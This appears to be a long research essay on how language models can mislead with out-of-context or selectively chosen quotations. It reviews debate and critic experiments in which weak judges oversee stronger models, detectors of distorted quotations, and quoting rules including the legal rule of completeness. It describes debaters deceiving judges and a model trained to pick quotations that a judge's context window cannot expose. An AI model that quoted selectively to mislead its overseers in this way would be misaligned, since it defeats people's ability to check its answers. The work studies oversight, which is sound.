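An opponent can correct a particular quotation only after seeing it, so if debate worked mainly by correction, replies should matter more than opening statements. With model judges, they don't seem to. In Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-Turbo judged best after one or two rounds, and a weaker judge got worse with more rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that judges were as accurate after one speech from each side as after two.

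That study also includes a comparison, *double consultancy*, that helps to separate the two effects. The judge reads arguments from two consultants who defend opposite answers but don't respond to each other.

| Procedure | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate raised the judge's accuracy by nine points over a single consultancy on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, adding a second consultant, a copy of the model, was enough to produce almost all of that gain. On hard questions, it produced a little over half, and the remaining 3.7 points may have come from the debaters responding to each other.

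For selective evidence, it may not matter which effect is at work. If one side quotes a fall in hospital admissions and the other quotes a rise in deaths, the judge has both facts, even if neither side mentions the other's quotation. A contextomy is harder to outweigh. If one side quotes Adams on the best of all possible worlds and the other quotes a letter in which he praises religion, the judge might conclude that Adams was inconsistent. To show that he never held the view in the first quotation, someone has to supply the rest of the first letter.

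Replies may matter more to people than to models. The judge in the debate about the Cubans leaned the wrong way after the opening statements and changed sides because of what the debaters said later. Michael and colleagues think open-ended debate also improves the opening statements, since a debater who may have to defend a claim for several more rounds has reason not to make a false one.

They offer this as one explanation for why debate didn't help in two earlier experiments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both did not make other people more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments,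 and judges did about as well with the arguments as without them.

These debates were shorter, and their judges could see the whole passage for 90 seconds, whereas Michael and colleagues' judges saw only the quotations. A person who can skim the text may pay little attention to the debaters, or may already have found whatever they would have quoted. We can't tell which difference explains the null results, because the later experiments changed several things at once. But a user with the contract open in another window is arguably more like the judges in the 2022 experiments than like those who saw only quotations.

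### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Debate helps in these experiments partly because it gives the judge text that the judge lacked. When the judge has all the material, the benefit is smaller and less reliable. Khan and colleagues tried GPT-4 as both debater and judge on ten sets of general questions, with no hidden text, and debate lowered accuracy on all but one. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weak models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller there than in the experiments with hidden stories, according to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

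In their own experiment, published in May 2026, Elasky and colleagues used much newer models to test when an opponent helps such a judge. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as critic, then decided whether to agree, and a weaker model judged the solution. The judge could see the entire problem and had no quotations to verify. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions.

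The critic raised judges' scores compared with consultancy in three of the five pairs of models. The gain was 14.0 points when Gemini 3.1 Pro argued before Gemini 3 Flash, 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.6 argued before Opus 4.5, and 14.0 for a pair of Qwen models, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairs. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The researchers also tried a second consultant in the programming tasks, but that didn't produce the gain.

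Elasky and colleagues found that two things distinguished the successful pairs. The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It seems to have relied on the critic instead of checking for itself. The researchers acknowledge that, with five pairs, their explanation is only a plausible hypothesis.

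The same two requirements would apply to an opponent who supplies the context of a quotation. First, the opponent has to be better than the judge at noticing that something is missing, which is easy to arrange if only the opponent has the source. Second, the judge has to read the added context and consider whether it changes the meaning of the quotation. The judge learns very little from the accusation alone, because a debater can claim that any quotation is taken out of context.

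In the successful pairs, the judges' scores stayed within three points of the critic's own. For code and puzzles, having a critic that good is much better than having none. But the close scores also mean that the judges added almost nothing to what the critic knew, so they are likely to miss any passage the critic misses. Replies after the critic's first statement again made no difference.

### Longer and more disputed sources

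The experiments with hidden stories used texts of about 5,000 words. A 400-page contract might have 200,000, forty times as many. Michael and colleagues' debates revealed about 1,000 characters of a story on average, and the same amount would be less than 0.1% of the contract. That may be enough if the answer is in a single clause, but not if it depends on a definition on page 12, an exception on page 210 and an amendment in an appendix.

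Finding the right passage was already the main weakness in short stories, and a longer source makes the search harder for both sides. But the side looking for a misleading quotation has more sentences to choose from and may be able to use any of several, while the opponent may need one particular passage. Using two copies of the same model evenly matches the two sides, but the copies may overlook the same things. Yeginbergen and colleagues' small models took most of their citations from the first documents they received, and an opponent with the same tendency would miss whatever the quoting model had missed near the end.

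Khan and colleagues also selected questions for which every earlier reader with enough time had chosen the same answer. In each debate, the judge knew that one of the two debaters was right. In ordinary use, both may be wrong, or the first answer may be right and the opponent may have to search for an objection. An opponent who gets credit only for winning will then produce misleading quotations as well as expose them. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree, so it did not have to object.

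Fiction also suits an experiment because the judges have no stake in it and no firm opinions beforehand about, for example, Pashkov's motives. Michael and colleagues caution that their experiment included neither judges with strong prior views nor political and ethical questions, the subjects on which people most often accuse each other of quoting out of context.

An opponent may expose a misleading quotation without settling the question under debate. With a transcript of Trump's speech, an opponent could show in two sentences that the *Panorama* clip misrepresents it, but the judge might still not know whether the speech helped to incite the attack on the Capitol. Experiments that score only the final answer would not count this as a success, even though the judge would have learned exactly what was wrong with the quotation.

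## Can people or automatic checkers recognise a distorting quotation?

Even if an opponent quotes the missing passage, the judge still has to notice that it changes the meaning of the original quotation or outweighs it. A reader or a program can therefore miss a distorting quotation either without seeing the missing context or despite seeing it. Supplying more of the source helps in the first case, but a checker that has already ignored the context may well ignore it again.

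### Readers who see the context too late

False impressions also persisted in McGlone's experiments, which fits other research on corrections. In a typical experiment, people read a news report about an invented event, such as a fire. The report first suggests arson and later retracts the suggestion. People often still attribute the fire to arson, even if they remember the retraction. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*.

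Someone who sees a shortened quotation and later reads the whole passage is in much the same position. Restoring the context of a quotation means repeating the misleading words, and it isn't clear whether this repetition helps. In research on corrections, reminders of a false story made the correction more or less effective depending on how they brought back the false details. Readers also seem to carry over an interpretation along with the exact wording. In one experiment, people were more likely to take a line in a story as sarcastic if they had already seen the same line in an earlier story.

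This evidence is indirect because it concerns retractions. Readers may find it easier to accept what a speaker meant, once they see the rest of the passage, than to accept that a statement was wrong.

Many people who judge a model's quotations can't look up the context, including GopherCite's raters and the human judges in the debates about stories. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study could consult the text, but when they accepted a wrong answer, we can't tell whether they missed the relevant sentence or read it and discounted it.

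### Comparing headlines with articles

Newspaper headlines are a convenient place to look for distorted quotations because the article usually quotes the speaker at greater length. In *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, Song, Song and colleagues (2023) describe QuoteCSE, a detector they built for Korean news. It uses BERT, an older kind of language model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers (a *vector*) instead of writing a reply.

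The researchers sampled 2,000 articles with a quotation in the headline, and two journalism students sorted the quotations. They called a quotation *modified* if the article contained a quotation with the same meaning in different words, and *contextomized* if the meaning had changed. One headline about government spending quoted a prediction, "A debt crisis, like Greece, is on the horizon", but in the article a financial expert gives a conditional warning, "If we do not maintain our fiscal health, we may end up like Greece."

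The label "contextomized" covers only part of contextomy as defined here, and it also covers altered quotations. The headline is an example, because its words are not the expert's, and a verbatim check would catch it. Song and colleagues also excluded every headline quotation that appeared word for word in the article, reasoning that a simple text search could deal with those. If a headline shortened a politician's remark as people have shortened John Adams's letter, the quotation would match the article and the researchers would have left it out. Their results therefore provide no evidence about distorting quotations that pass a verbatim check.

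After the exclusions, 1,600 quotations remained, of which 814 were contextomized and 786 modified. That was too few to teach a model much about meaning, so the researchers first trained it on unlabelled articles by *contrastive learning*, which moves the vectors of similar texts closer together and those of different texts further apart. They relied on a rule of journalism, that a quotation in a headline should have a counterpart in the article. For each headline quotation, the training went as follows:

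1. A program found the most similar quotation in the article and treated it as the *positive* example, which should mean the same.
2. It picked another quotation from the same article at random as a *hard negative*. This is hard to tell apart from the headline because it concerns the same subject.
3. It used quotations from other articles as additional, easier negatives.
4. The training adjusted the model so that the headline quotation became more similar to the positive example than to any of the negatives.

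For article *i*, the quantity that the training reduces is

$$
L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\operatorname{sim}(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j}\left(e^{\operatorname{sim}(h_i,\,h_j^+)/\tau} + e^{\operatorname{sim}(h_i,\,h_j^-)/\tau}\right)}
$$

where *h* is the vector of the headline quotation, *h*⁺ that of the positive example and *h*⁻ that of the hard negative. The function sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, the sum runs over a batch of 16 articles, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. *L* approaches zero when the headline quotation is far more similar to its counterpart than to anything else.

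If a headline had distorted its quotation, this training would teach the model that the distortion and the original mean the same thing. Song and colleagues therefore dropped articles in which the best match had a similarity below 0.75, and trained the model on 69,020 of the rest. Finally, they used the labelled quotations to train a small classifier, which compares a headline quotation with its nearest match in the article and decides whether the meaning has changed.

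QuoteCSE reached an F1 score of 0.77. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged quotations that are contextomized, with *recall*, the share of contextomized quotations that the detector flags. An ordinary BERT classifier trained on the same labels scored 0.754. Just over half of the quotations were contextomized, so flagging all of them would score about 0.67, which makes 0.77 a modest result. Without the hard negatives, QuoteCSE scored 0.674, no better than flagging everything.

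Even this score would be worse in everyday use, where distorted quotations are presumably much rarer than in the test. Suppose a detector flags 77% of distorted quotations and 23% of fair ones, which gives an F1 of about 0.77 when half are distorted. If only 1% are distorted, then among 10,000 quotations it will correctly flag 77 and raise 2,277 false alarms, so about one flag in thirty will be right. If 10% are distorted, about 27% of the flags will be right. Nobody knows what share of quotations in language models' answers are distorted, so we can't say how useful such a detector would be for them.

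QuoteCSE raised some false alarms because it didn't have enough context. One headline quoted "Prison-like conditions... Poor food". In the article, the speaker says in one quotation that living in Sapporo feels like being in prison and in another that the food is poor. The headline combines the two fairly, but the classifier compared it with only one quotation, so it found no match. It also had no access to the reporter's own sentences, which might explain when or why someone made a remark.

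### When more context doesn't help

Selective evidence is harder to detect than an altered headline because each sentence may be accurate and neutral. In *Context in Informational Bias Detection*, van den Berg and Markert (2020) studied a related problem in American news called *informational bias*, where the background information in an article sways readers' opinion of someone, even if the wording is factual. For example, annotators marked as biased a plain statement that Mike Huckabee had long been governor of Arkansas, because it reflected well on him in a report that he was running for president.

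The articles covered 100 events, each reported by Fox News, the *New York Times* and the Huffington Post. Annotators read whole articles and found informational bias in 1,221 of 7,977 sentences. A detector given one sentence at a time had an F1 score of 42 out of 100. When van den Berg and Markert also gave it the neighbouring sentences, its score fell to between 37 and 39.

They suspect the fall occurred because grouping the sentences left too few training examples. The fall is probably weak evidence about current models, which can read a paragraph without special training. But it does show that a detector can have the relevant context and fail to make good use of it.

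Coverage of the same event by the other two outlets did improve the detector, possibly because comparing the articles can reveal what one mentions and the others don't. A checker may need more than the neighbouring sentences to recognise selective evidence too.

### True statements that don't apply to the question

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models respond to accurate statements that point to a wrong answer. For example, a model might be asked for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 and then read a true statement of the rate on 1 January 2016. Because the statement gives its date, a careful reader could reject it as evidence without further context.

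For comparison, the researchers also wrote a false statement for each question. In this case it would give the 2016 rate as the rate for 2015, so both statements support the same wrong answer. The 959 multiple-choice questions included similar mismatches between places and between people or things with the same name. Six fairly small open models answered them, and the researchers looked only at the questions each model had answered correctly without any statement. The table shows how often the models then switched to the wrong answer.

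| Misleading statement | Shown alone | Shown with a correct statement |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about another date, place or thing | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

The fall from 29.3% to 0.9% suggests that most mistakes caused by true statements happened because the models lacked the relevant information. One model, OLMo-2-13B, switched 72.8% of the time, which raised the 29.3% average considerably. The other five averaged 20.6%.

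The models also failed to detect some visible mismatches. In a separate test on 200 of the questions, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether each true statement applied to its question. None did, but the models answered correctly only 62.4% of the time. When a model had identified the mismatch, it still chose the wrong answer to the question itself in 20.3% of cases. The two tasks were separate requests, so we can't tell whether the model detected the mismatch while answering the question.

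The experiment didn't use quotations as such, and a contextomy could resemble either type of statement. If a model quotes the 2016 rate with its date, the quotation is fair but irrelevant. If the model leaves out the date, the quotation seems to answer the question about 2015 but gives the wrong rate, much as the false statement does. The 21.0% in the table may therefore be a better guide to contextomy than the 0.9%.

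That 21.0% depends on the order of the statements. Models chose the wrong answer 3.9% of the time when the correct statement came first and 38.1% when the false one did. A judge usually reads a quotation before its context, which is the less favourable order. The first statement was also closer to the question in the prompt, so Wang and colleagues can't tell whether it had more influence because it came first or because it was closer. The comparison with quotations may also be too pessimistic, because the false statement contradicts the correct one outright, whereas the missing half of a sentence usually explains how to read the other half.

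Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models to use only statements that applied to the question, and to decline to answer if there were none. When the models had only the true but irrelevant statement, wrong answers that it supported fell from 29.3% to 15.1%. But correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models now declined to answer 77.9% of the time, as instructed. The instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when they had only the correct statement, which they should have used. If we warn a checker about misleading quotations, it may likewise accept fewer of them only because it rejects more quotations of every kind.

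### Model judges that see both sides

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave judges the contrary evidence, so their errors couldn't come from failing to find it. The claims and evidence came from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset in which annotators collected evidence about each claim as questions and answers. The test used all four of the dataset's verdicts, with 150 claims labelled "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking", 35 labelled "not enough evidence", 50 labelled "supported" and 50 labelled "refuted".

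The instructions strongly favoured the conflicting verdict. Judges were to prefer it if the evidence supported some parts of a claim and refuted others, or both supported and refuted the same part. They were also to prefer it if the claim was literally true but left out context that would change the impression it gave, or if it presented a true figure misleadingly. The instructions forbade treating such claims as simply refuted, and all three worked examples had the conflicting verdict.

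All four models Xu tested still often answered "supports" or "refutes" for the conflicting claims. Xu calls this error *cherry-pick override*, because the judge picks one side of the evidence even though it could give a verdict that reflects both. The table shows how often this happened with these full instructions, with only the names of the verdicts and a few words on each, and with the full instructions after the judge had listed the evidence on both sides.

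| Judge | Full instructions | Verdict names only | Full instructions, after listing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 22.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 38.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 25.0% |

When the instructions gave only the names of the verdicts, the judges chose a side on about six in ten conflicting claims. To find out which part of the full instructions helped, Xu tried an intermediate version that defined the conflicting verdict and told judges not to simply refute mixed claims, but left out the list of conditions and the examples. GPT-5.6 Terra did exactly as well with this version as with the full instructions, and Claude Sonnet 5 did nearly as well. The error rate rose to 61.7% for gpt-oss-120b and 46.7% for Mistral Small 4, so these two seem to have needed the extra detail.

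The full instructions probably caused more one-sided claims to be wrongly judged conflicting, although Xu's account is inconsistent. Xu reports in one passage that this error was less common with the full instructions than with the bare names, but in another that it became rarer when the instructions were removed. The figures fit the second passage better. Mistral Small 4 made this error on 18% of one-sided claims under the full instructions, and the two conditions differed by 15 points, so its rate with the bare names was either 3% or 33%. A rate of 33% would be surprising for a judge that rarely gave the conflicting verdict even where it was right. If the rate was 3%, the instructions still reduced errors overall, since they removed 57 on the 150 conflicting claims and added about 15 on the 100 one-sided ones.

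### Seeing the conflict and choosing a side

A judge can have both sides of the evidence in its prompt without recognising that they conflict. Xu therefore gave each model the same claims and evidence in a new conversation that didn't mention verdicts. He asked whether the evidence contained both important support and important refutation, and asked for a quoted passage for each.

GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. Where they had correctly chosen a side, they reported two-sided evidence only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively, so they weren't finding conflicts everywhere. Xu discarded the results for the other two models because this test too often missed conflicts in claims that the same model had judged conflicting.

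These results suggest that in about two thirds of their errors, the two models could recognise the conflict but still gave a verdict for one side. Xu cautions that a model that recognises a conflict when asked about it may not have recognised it while reaching its verdict.

The last column of the table shows the results of an attempt to connect the two steps. Each judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with that list available. Three of the four judges improved, but many errors remained. In most of the remaining errors by GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the judge had itself listed the opposing evidence. This was true of 23 of Claude Sonnet 5's 33 errors.

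Listing the evidence reduced GPT-5.6 Terra's errors on the conflicting claims by 17, but also led it to wrongly label 11 more of the one-sided claims as conflicting. For gpt-oss-120b, the improvement came without any such increase.

### Voting, confidence and a separate checker

Xu tested several other remedies on a panel of three slightly older models that decided by majority vote. The panel wrongly chose a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims (18.7%). In almost half of these cases, one model had not chosen a side, but the other two outvoted it. When Xu let a single vote for "conflicting" decide the verdict, the error rate fell to 10.0%, but accuracy on one-sided claims also fell, from 78% to 67%.

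The panel was almost as confident when it wrongly chose a side (0.90 on average) as when it chose one correctly (0.93), so any confidence threshold that removed most of the errors would also have removed many correct verdicts. This matters because systems often send only uncertain cases to a person for review.

A separate model that divided each claim into parts and checked each part for mixed evidence caught 13 of the 28 errors, but it raised a false alarm on 21 of the 100 one-sided claims. It did much worse as a replacement for the panel, with 39% accuracy on those claims, because it couldn't distinguish the most important parts of a claim from the rest.

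No one model is clearly the best checker on these results. gpt-oss-120b had the highest error rate of the four models on the first set of claims, but the lowest on a second set, which Xu built by combining Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit. Its verdicts also changed on 22% of the claims when a different provider ran it with the same prompt.

### Were the judges wrong?

All these error rates assume that the dataset's labels are right. For example, one claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with a confidence of 0.96, which counts as an error because the annotators labelled the evidence as conflicting. Someone who reads the claim as being about people in general could defend the panel's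 answer.

Xu calls the rates conservative lower bounds because the instructions included arguments for the conflicting verdict. That is fair as a claim about how the judges would behave under more neutral wording. But if some labels are wrong, some of the counted errors are correct verdicts, and the true error rate could be lower than reported.

The dataset also uses one verdict for both mixed evidence and cherry-picking, and its claims need not contain quotations. So the rates don't measure how often a judge would accept a contextomy after reading the sentences around it. The judges may simply tend to give definite answers, since they also chose a side on between 8.6% and 28.6% of the claims with too little evidence, where there was no conflict to ignore.

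People had trouble with the conflicting label too. Two reviewers independently assessed 20 claims under the same written guidelines, choosing one of five options for each, and agreed on only 10. One reviewer thought the conflict should stand unresolved in three claims, and the other thought so in two different claims. By contrast, Song and colleagues' two annotators agreed almost perfectly about headlines (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only after eight rounds of training.

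Twenty claims are too few to establish a rate of disagreement, and the two tasks differed in more than one way. Still, the contrast is consistent with people agreeing more easily on whether a short quotation changes the meaning of its source than on whether one part of the evidence outweighs another. Detectors of selective evidence may therefore be trained on less reliable labels than detectors of contextomy.

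Some of the disagreement may come from the claims themselves. In a separate reading, one person saw the 20 claims without their evidence and judged that 9 were too vague to check. Four of the 9 gave no date or period, and another four used words such as "unfair" without a standard for applying them.

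## Which quoting rules would make distortion harder?

Checkers can miss a distortion even when they have the context, so it may be easier to stop models from producing distorting quotations. Developers could restrict what a model may quote, or require other text to accompany the quotation. Most of these rules give the judge more to read, which is a drawback because the judge relied on the model to avoid reading the source.

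### Showing the neighbouring sentences

The simplest rule is to show a fixed window of text around each quotation. In the invented trial report, showing one sentence on each side of "The drug cut hospital admissions by 40% in the first month" adds only 19 words, and readers learn from them that the benefit didn't last and that more of the treated patients died. The same rule would have exposed the distortion in the quotations about homeopathy and fossil hominids, because the caveat came immediately after the first and the sentence before the second showed what the writer meant.

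But if the report mentions the deaths forty pages later, in a chapter on side effects, the judge would see nothing wrong in the window. At 500 words a page, the window would have to be 20,000 words longer to include that passage, and the developer can't know in advance how far to extend it.

John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a leading treatise on American evidence law, faced the same difficulty when considering how much of a statement a court should hear. Bouck (2025), in *Two Rules of Completeness*, quotes him as saying that the proper unit is "the whole of thought", whatever its length on the page, and that any fixed test will be difficult for the law to use.

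A model can also get round a rule that shows the judge a window of text around each quotation. Long reports often give their main result with a caveat in the results chapter and repeat it without the caveat in the summary, so the model can quote the summary. If training rewards a model for convincing a judge who sees one sentence on each side of a quotation, it favours quotations whose neighbouring sentences don't undermine them. A window therefore catches careless quotation better than it stops a model that has learned what its judge can see.

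The experiments on checkers give only indirect and mixed evidence about windows of surrounding text. Wang and colleagues' models made far fewer mistakes when a correct statement accompanied the misleading one, but van den Berg and Markert's bias detector did worse when given the neighbouring sentences.

### Whole sentences and marked gaps

A program could also accept only complete sentences. This rule would exclude "The drug cut hospital admissions by 40%", which stops before "in the first month", and the quotation that cuts off Bill Gates before he mentions an increase. It would make quotations only slightly longer. But Perez and colleagues' agents were allowed to copy only whole sentences, and they still misled many readers.

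Banning ellipses would stop splices within a quotation, such as "The drug cut hospital admissions by 40% … by the sixth month". In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, a ban would have done very little harm, because seven of the fourteen models had no accepted quotations with an ellipsis. But it would sometimes remove useful context, such as the heading that GopherCite's sample quotation joined to the line about Punta de Tarifa.

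A model could evade a ban on joining two passages into one quotation by quoting them separately. For claims with at least one matching quotation, GPT-5.4 already gave an average of 1.74 and Claude Opus 5 gave 1.62. A judge who reads two genuine fragments one after the other may assume they belong together.

A better rule may be to allow gaps and have a program label each one with its size. The program can locate both pieces in the source, so it can insert "[19 words omitted]" or, for a recording, "[55 minutes later]". With that label, viewers of the *Panorama* clip could not have taken Trump's two remarks for one continuous passage. They still wouldn't have known what he said in between, but a large gap would have given them a reason to look. The same label could go between separate quotations from one source.

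### Asking for fuller quotations

Zhang and colleagues tested a change to the prompt that needs no new software. Their original prompt told the models to quote "a SHORT verbatim passage". In another run, they asked instead for a verbatim passage that supports every point of the claim, and kept everything else the same.

Quotations became 27% longer. Among claims with a matching quotation, the share that were fully supported rose for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average. For Opus 5, the share of all claims fully supported by verbatim quotations rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. The 37.1% was slightly low by chance, and the gain is about 13 points when measured more fairly against the average of three runs with the original prompt.

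GPT-4.1 mini got worse, falling from 13.2% to 8.3%. It attached quotations to fewer of its claims, and copied fewer of them correctly.

The result shows that models quote too little partly because developers ask them to be brief. A longer quotation may include a qualification, but the new instruction doesn't require one. "The drug cut hospital admissions by 40%" supports every point of a claim in the same words, so a model could follow the instruction and still quote out of context. In a more relevant test, models would be told to include any nearby words that limit the claim, and someone would then compare the quotations with the guidelines.

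### Rewriting a quotation so that it stands alone

Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, define decontextualisation as rewriting a sentence, using its context, so that it keeps its meaning and readers can interpret it alone. They collected rewritten sentences from Wikipedia and trained models to produce more.

Rewriting a quotation works well when readers can't tell what a word like "it" refers to. For example, "It cut admissions by 40%" can become "The drug cut hospital admissions by 40%". Rewriting might also have prevented GopherCite's mistake about firemen, if the new sentence had included the fact that the fireman was a character in a novel.

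But a clear sentence can still mislead. "The drug cut hospital admissions by 40% in the first month" is easy to interpret, so a system that adds context only to unclear sentences would leave out the deaths.

Later methods have similar limits. *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024) uses Choi and colleagues' model, which first decides whether rewriting a sentence is feasible, infeasible or unnecessary. If rewriting is infeasible or unnecessary, the system passes on the original sentence, so a reader who sees only the result can't tell whether the sentence was already clear or couldn't be rewritten.

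The prompts in *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) tell models to keep the rewritten sentence as close as possible to the original. The researchers expect that adding attributions or comparisons may not make a sentence clearer, and that the scoring may wrongly penalise them. That is reasonable if the goal is clarity. But the shortened John Adams quotation misleads because it leaves out something like an attribution, that he was reporting an exclamation he had held back. The homeopathy quotation leaves out a comparison between weaker and better trials.

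Rewriting a quotation also means that a verbatim check no longer works, since some of the words are now the model's. A developer could show the original beside the new version, which more than doubles the reading, or put the additions in square brackets. But bracketed words can supply the wrong context, as Robert Kofahl's did in the quotation about fossils.

### Letting someone demand the rest

A system could let the judge request the text surrounding a quotation, instead of adding context to every one. A program should supply that text from the source, so that the adviser can't choose where it ends. In the consultancy about the Cuban arms sale, a judge with a button that showed the next few lines could have read the Cubans' claim that a Russian had framed them.

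However, the judge has to suspect something first. An opponent who has read the source is better placed to know when to ask, and American courts let opponents do so under the *rule of completeness*. Capra and Richter (2020), in *Evidentiary Irony and the Incomplete Rule of Completeness*, trace the principle back to at least the seventeenth century. The federal version, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, dates from 1975. If one party introduces all or part of a statement, the opponent can insist on adding the rest, or a separate statement, if it "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time".

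Suppose a murder defendant told the police that he had owned the murder weapon but sold it months before the murder. If the prosecution introduces only the first half of that statement, the jury will probably think he admitted owning the weapon at the time of the murder. Under Rule 106, the defence can insist that the second half be introduced too.

Before 2023, some courts refused such requests because of the *hearsay* rules, which restrict using out-of-court statements to prove what they assert. Prosecutors may use a defendant's own statements against him, but the defendant generally can't introduce them in his favour. Prosecutors could also object that a confession was oral, because Rule 106 then covered only written and recorded statements.

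Capra and Richter proposed removing both obstacles. Capra was also the reporter to the committee that advises on the rules, so he was not a disinterested critic. The new wording, in the Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, took effect on 1 December 2023. It covers every kind of statement and allows completion despite a hearsay objection. In its note, the committee reasons that a party who presents a distortion has forfeited the right to keep out its correction. Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello (2023) reprint the note in a supplement to their textbook *Evidence*.

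The opponent can normally demand the missing part without waiting for a later turn. According to *§ 29.02 Rationale*, a commentary on the rule, this is the rule's key feature, because correcting the quotation later may not be enough. That fits the research in which people kept relying on a false report after reading its retraction.

The fairness condition keeps the right narrow. The first party must have created a false impression of the statement, and the added text must correct it. Added text that only contradicts the quoted part doesn't qualify. In *United States v. Williams*, prosecutors introduced a defendant's confession to owning a gun, and the court did not make them include his earlier denial, because leaving it out didn't change what the confession meant. In another case that Capra and Richter cite, the court refused to add testimony that came many pages earlier and was unrelated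 to the quoted questions.

Rule 106 is therefore mainly a remedy for contextomy. The deaths reported forty pages later don't change the meaning of the sentence about admissions, although they matter more in judging the drug. Whether a court would require them might depend on how broadly it reads the rule. Bouck distinguishes a narrow standard, which admits only what clarifies the part already introduced, from a broad one, which admits whatever the jury needs for context and a fair understanding. He favours the broad standard, but his cases show how hard it is to separate the two. In one murder case, prosecutors played parts of an interview in which the suspect seemed remorseless. The trial judge excluded the parts in which he cried, but had offered to let the jury see the whole recording.

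In court, a party that fails to get the rest of a statement admitted under Rule 106 may still be able to introduce contrary evidence when it presents its own case. Someone judging a model's answer may have no later chance to see contrary evidence, so copying the narrow rule would leave selective evidence unanswered.

A very broad right would cause trouble too. Wigmore wanted the narrow standard partly because opponents might use completion to introduce evidence that the court would otherwise exclude. A debater limited to 150 words could likewise demand pages of adjoining text to get extra space or bury an awkward quotation. Someone would have to rule on each demand, and a model doing so would need to judge whether the missing words change the meaning, which is what checkers find difficult.

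Courts have used such a rule for centuries, so it is workable in court. That history doesn't show how many jurors the rule has kept from forming a false impression, or whether it would help someone who has only a few minutes to check an AI answer.

### Searching the source for passages against the claim

To counter selective evidence, a second model, or the same model in a new conversation, could take the claim and search the whole source for anything that weakens it. The judge would then see the strongest passages the model found. In the trial report, this search could find the deaths whether they were in the next sentence or forty pages later.

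In Zhang and colleagues' search for missing support, the model had to copy its evidence from the guideline sections, and a program discarded anything that didn't match. A search for objections needs the same safeguard. It also needs a context check, because a passage against the claim can be quoted out of context just as easily as one in its favour.

It is less certain how thorough such a search would be. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared a single search with several methods that kept looking for evidence. Their main tests used one small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. Of 128 claims with known evidence in Wikipedia, one search of the full collection gave the judge all the needed sentences for 109. Two methods that proposed follow-up searches completed the evidence for at most three more claims in either of the two Wikipedia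 datasets, and used roughly two to five times as many model calls.

An agent that chose its own searches did worse. It found complete evidence for 98 of the claims but passed it on for only 85. The judge could read at most eight passages, so any search system also had to choose which passages to keep. A search for objections would require the same choice, and a weak objection could take the place of a strong one.

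These methods searched 20.8 million passages for evidence on either side. Searching one contract for objections is a smaller task, and a stronger model might do it well. But the results are a reason to measure what a search finds and delivers before assuming that more searching will help. When a search finds no objections, or an opponent raises none, how reassuring that is depends on how reliable the search or the opponent is.

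### Requiring the judge to declare a conflict

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested rules for accepting a verdict. Their judge decided whether the evidence supported or refuted a claim, was conflicting, or was insufficient. It also marked which side each passage favoured and estimated how much of the claim the evidence covered. A program then applied four rules, and replaced any verdict that broke one with "not enough information":

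- **Stance:** a verdict for or against the claim needs at least one passage that the judge marked on the same side with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- **Coverage:** a "supported" verdict requires the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- **Conflict:** if the judge marked passages on both sides, it must give the "conflicting" verdict, and it may give that verdict only if it marked both sides.
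- **Attribution:** if the claim contains a reporting phrase such as "said" or "according to", a second model call checks that the evidence establishes who said what and when.

On 293 claims, with small collections in which the evidence was easy to find, the rules changed 24 verdicts.

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Correct verdict lost | Wrong verdict corrected | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
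| Stance | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

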